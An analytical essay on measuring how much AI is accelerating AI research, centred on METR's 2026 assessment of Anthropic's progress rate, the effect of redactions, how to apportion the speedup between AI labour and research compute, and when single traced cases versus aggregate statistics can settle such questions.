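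OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and an index of model capabilities, but only the index measures the models themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If that coding is the main thing slowing research, the 79% in the headline matters much less than it seems to.

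### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most ambitious aggregate study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

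The main measure was AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace, relative to the earlier one |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
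| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. A different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The drop to 1.4 is also hard to interpret. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its own internal benchmarks, which would make its index run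 high. That paper was about Mythos Preview, but the concern applies to any index that a developer computes for itself.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that with only public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise rose at the old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. It remains possible that scores both jumped and began rising faster. When dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), the pace after the jump was still about 1.6 times the earlier one.

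Readers can't check much of the rest. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

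An outsider is therefore relying on the testimony of a careful reader, METR. That is better than an announcement by Anthropic, which had its own reasons to care how the findings sounded. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Brinsa gives an example of how much a public statement can hide. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but its private report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two.

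### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now works at 1.9 times its old pace, that would mean it could have reached about 1.2 times that old pace without AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). METR calls its guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

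The share matters because Anthropic's safety policy refers to it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

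METR is confident that training compute didn't grow any faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that this leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They have *K* times as many ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times as much compute. Progress then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for everything else.

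The result depends on how much compute Anthropic moved to experiments, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his concession that extra compute would add less because each unit probably costs more than the last, as the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from customers. But by his calculation, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute before AI's share returned to 80%.

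A more basic reply is that, on Tadepalli's own account, the company added the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI, it would not have had that reason to add compute, so the whole 80% would disappear. If AI were removed but the extra compute stayed, only the 44% would disappear and the pace would be about 1.5. Both answers can be right, as often happens with joint causes. The first answers the question of what Anthropic would look like without AI. Tadepalli wants to know what would happen if governments restricted research compute, which depends on the separate contribution of compute.

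The same issue affects estimates of how much AI helps each researcher. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress, with training compute growing as before, requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour increases, the boost to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace. Staff at Anthropic gave a similar average, about twelve, in informal Slack polls, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If research compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, a boost of two to three times would have been enough, before allowing for easy improvements running out.

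Another rival explanation doesn't involve AI help. In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (training on the results of a model's own attempts) later than OpenAI did. METR's finding about total training compute doesn't exclude this, since a company can change how it divides its compute without increasing the total any faster. Both explanations predict the same benchmark trend, so the trend can't be used to tell them apart.

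### What one case can settle

Doctors have long had to decide when a single patient is enough. They normally treat one report of a bad reaction to a drug as a lead to follow up, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (2006), the pharmacologists Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben described four exceptions:

- The drug or one of its by-products turns up in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone consists of the drug.
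- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as an ulcer in the gullet exactly where a tablet lodged.
- A physical or chemical test demonstrates that the drug directly causes the damage.
- The patient has an infection that came from the product, for instance because it was contaminated.

In each of these cases, the cause leaves a mark on the effect that nothing else is likely to leave. A software case can meet the same standard if, for example, the record shows that a model wrote a particular piece of code, that the running program contained it, and that training slowed down whenever someone removed it.

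Anthropic describes a case that comes close. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. If the logs match this account, they establish that the flag caused the crashes and that Claude found it. Anthropic adds that Claude did two to three days' work in about two hours. The two to three days is an estimate of how long people would have taken, which even a detailed record of Claude's work can't confirm.

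A large enough effect can also make further cases unnecessary. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Paul Glasziou and colleagues discuss a trick for removing a bead stuck up a child's nostril. A parent closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead often pops out within seconds, after hours without moving. They suggest that when a treatment changes the rate of an outcome more than about tenfold, bias alone is very unlikely to explain the change.

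The thousandfold fall in errors after Claude's 800 fixes easily passes this test, provided that the team counted errors the same way before and after. A 1% saving in training time doesn't pass, but it can still be clear if the timings vary by only a tenth of a percent, because clarity depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. In software, unlike with the beads, a faulty measurement can also produce a large apparent gain. Noise could not have produced the 147-fold speedup that Sakana announced, but an inefficient comparison program and a flawed test could have. An enormous gain in software is therefore a reason to check the test first.

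One case can also overturn a claim that something doesn't happen. Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions. A single well-traced example would make METR's conclusion out of date, whatever the averages looked like.

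Finally, a case can identify a mechanism. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. A trace could follow one such idea from the list where it had been waiting, through the code an agent wrote for it, to a change that the company kept. A rise in the number of experiments might only mean that researchers were running more pointless ones.

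| Question | Can one well-traced case answer it? | What else it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has an AI-originated change ever sped up training? | Yes | Nothing |
| Is it true that AI never does this without human ideas? | Yes, if the answer is no | A search for counterexamples, if none is known |
| How did this change work? | Yes | Nothing, for this change |
| How often do such attempts succeed? | No | A count of all attempts |
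| How much does a typical change save? | No | A random sample of changes |
| How much faster is the company improving? | No | The same measure over several years |
| What share of the acceleration is due to AI? | No | Estimates for the other causes, and a stated counterfactual |

### Why one case says little about the whole

The reported 1% cut in Gemini's training time, from AlphaEvolve's kernel, gives a sense of scale. If each further saving takes 1% off what remains, the cost after *n* savings is 0.99ⁿ of the original. Halving the cost requires

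*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69

savings. Perfect evidence for ten of them would explain a fall of less than 10%. To cut the cost to a third, roughly what the field has managed each year, would take about 109.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that matter more as models get larger. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. If a few changes dominate, tracing the right one would explain much of the gain, but an investigator would need an aggregate estimate to identify it.

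Likelihood ratios make the difference between the two kinds of claim precise. Suppose a company's models have begun to improve faster, and an investigator considers the three possibilities in the table. The company then presents one well-traced case. The record shows that an AI came up with a change, and repeated runs confirm that the change speeds up training by 1%. All the numbers are invented.

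| | AI is the main cause of the faster progress | AI has sped up training, but something else is the main cause | No AI-originated change has sped up training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the company could produce such a case | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Updated probability | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.004 |

The claim that an AI-originated change has sped up training is true in both of the first two columns. The case raises the claim's probability from 80% to 99.6%, because the case is 63 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. But the case is only 0.66 ÷ 0.60 = 1.1 times as likely when AI is the main cause as when AI merely helped, because a large company that uses AI everywhere could find one good example either way.

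The probability that AI is the main cause rises from 40% to 52%. Ten of those 12 points come from eliminating the third possibility, which alone would have brought the first two to 50% each. Someone who already assumed that AI helps a little should hardly change their mind.

Improvements chosen at random can be stronger evidence about AI's share than the best case in the company's history. Suppose "main cause" means that AI originated three-quarters of the improvements, and that under the rival explanation it originated a quarter. If the investigator draws one improvement at random and traces it to an AI, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, compared with 1.1 for the company's showpiece. If eight out of ten random draws trace to an AI, the ratio is 3⁸ ÷ 3² = 729. These calculations assume that all the improvements are about the same size and that people wouldn't have made them anyway.

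### How far a case generalises

A case might tell us about other cases if it was an especially hard one. The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in 1975 that some cases are "crucial" to a theory. If a theory holds where it seemed least likely to, it probably holds in easier cases, and if it fails where it seemed most likely to succeed, there is good reason to doubt it. One of his examples was Robert Michels's study of the German Social Democrats before the First World War. Michels believed that all organisations come to be ruled by a few people, and he found this even in a party committed to democracy.

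AlphaEvolve's kernel looks like a least-likely case for AI success, because Google's experts had already worked on it. An AI that could find a large speedup there should find plenty in code that nobody has tuned. But the kernel was also a most-likely case, because the system could time each version automatically and so could try many that failed. We can infer little from its success about how well an AI would choose a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good. People who cite a crucial case often consider only one source of difficulty, though the case may be easy in other respects.

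King, Keohane and Verba objected more broadly in *Designing Social Inquiry* that a single result may fit a theory for other reasons, because few outcomes have only one cause, measurements contain errors, and chance plays a part. In a software case, researchers can largely answer these objections by repeating runs and removing one change at a time. These checks make us surer about what happened in that case, but they don't show whether other cases resemble it.

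Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has studied what it takes to get from "it worked there" to "it will work here". *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), which she wrote with Jeremy Hardie, discusses a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that taught mothers how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh had disappointing results. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers had less effect. The lessons may have been just as good but lacked what Cartwright calls support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to have an effect.

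A trace is good for finding support factors. Longer test output helped the imaginary coding agent only because there were useful messages beyond line 50, the model could interpret them, and the prompt had enough room. Another team can check each of these conditions before copying the edit. If its harness already shows all the output, the edit will do nothing, even if the first team's evidence was perfect. An average gain over a hundred teams would help this team less, because it wouldn't show which conditions mattered.

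Organisations also learn from events too rare to average. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how they examine one event in great detail, bring in people who interpret it differently, and consider what nearly happened. Airlines, for example, can study near-collisions as well as crashes. The paper warns that such events are ambiguous, since a near-collision shows both that the danger was real and that the pilots avoided it.

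The same applies when an AI catches a fault just before it would have ruined a training run. The catch is evidence that the AI is useful, but also that the process lets serious faults get that far. Unlike an airline, though, an AI developer can often find out what would have happened by restoring the checkpoint on a few machines and letting the fault continue.

### Checking a trace and an aggregate against each other

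An aggregate measure can expose exaggerated cases. Suppose a company lists 80 AI-originated changes from one year, each of which cut the cost of training by 1%. Together they should have cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by 55%, since 0.99⁸⁰ is about 0.45. If the company's own figures show a fall of only 30%, then some of the savings are false, some overlap, or something else made training more expensive. If costs did fall by 55%, but had also fallen by 55% in each year before AI could help, the AI may have been making improvements that people would otherwise have made.

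Traces can also show what makes up an aggregate. To test nostalgebraist's proposed explanation, someone inside Anthropic could list the changes that contributed most to its recent models and trace each one. If most of them came from scaling up reinforcement learning, and dated plans show that researchers had decided on it before agents were very useful, AI's share should be well below 80%. If most were ideas that had been held up for months until someone could write the code, METR's guess would seem much more plausible.

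METR could do this on its next visit by drawing perhaps 30 improvements at random, giving larger ones a greater chance of selection, and applying the same tests to each. Anthropic could redact every technical detail and still let METR publish how many of the 30 depended on AI. If 18 did, the estimated share would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 78%. The range is still wide, but readers would know how METR arrived at it.
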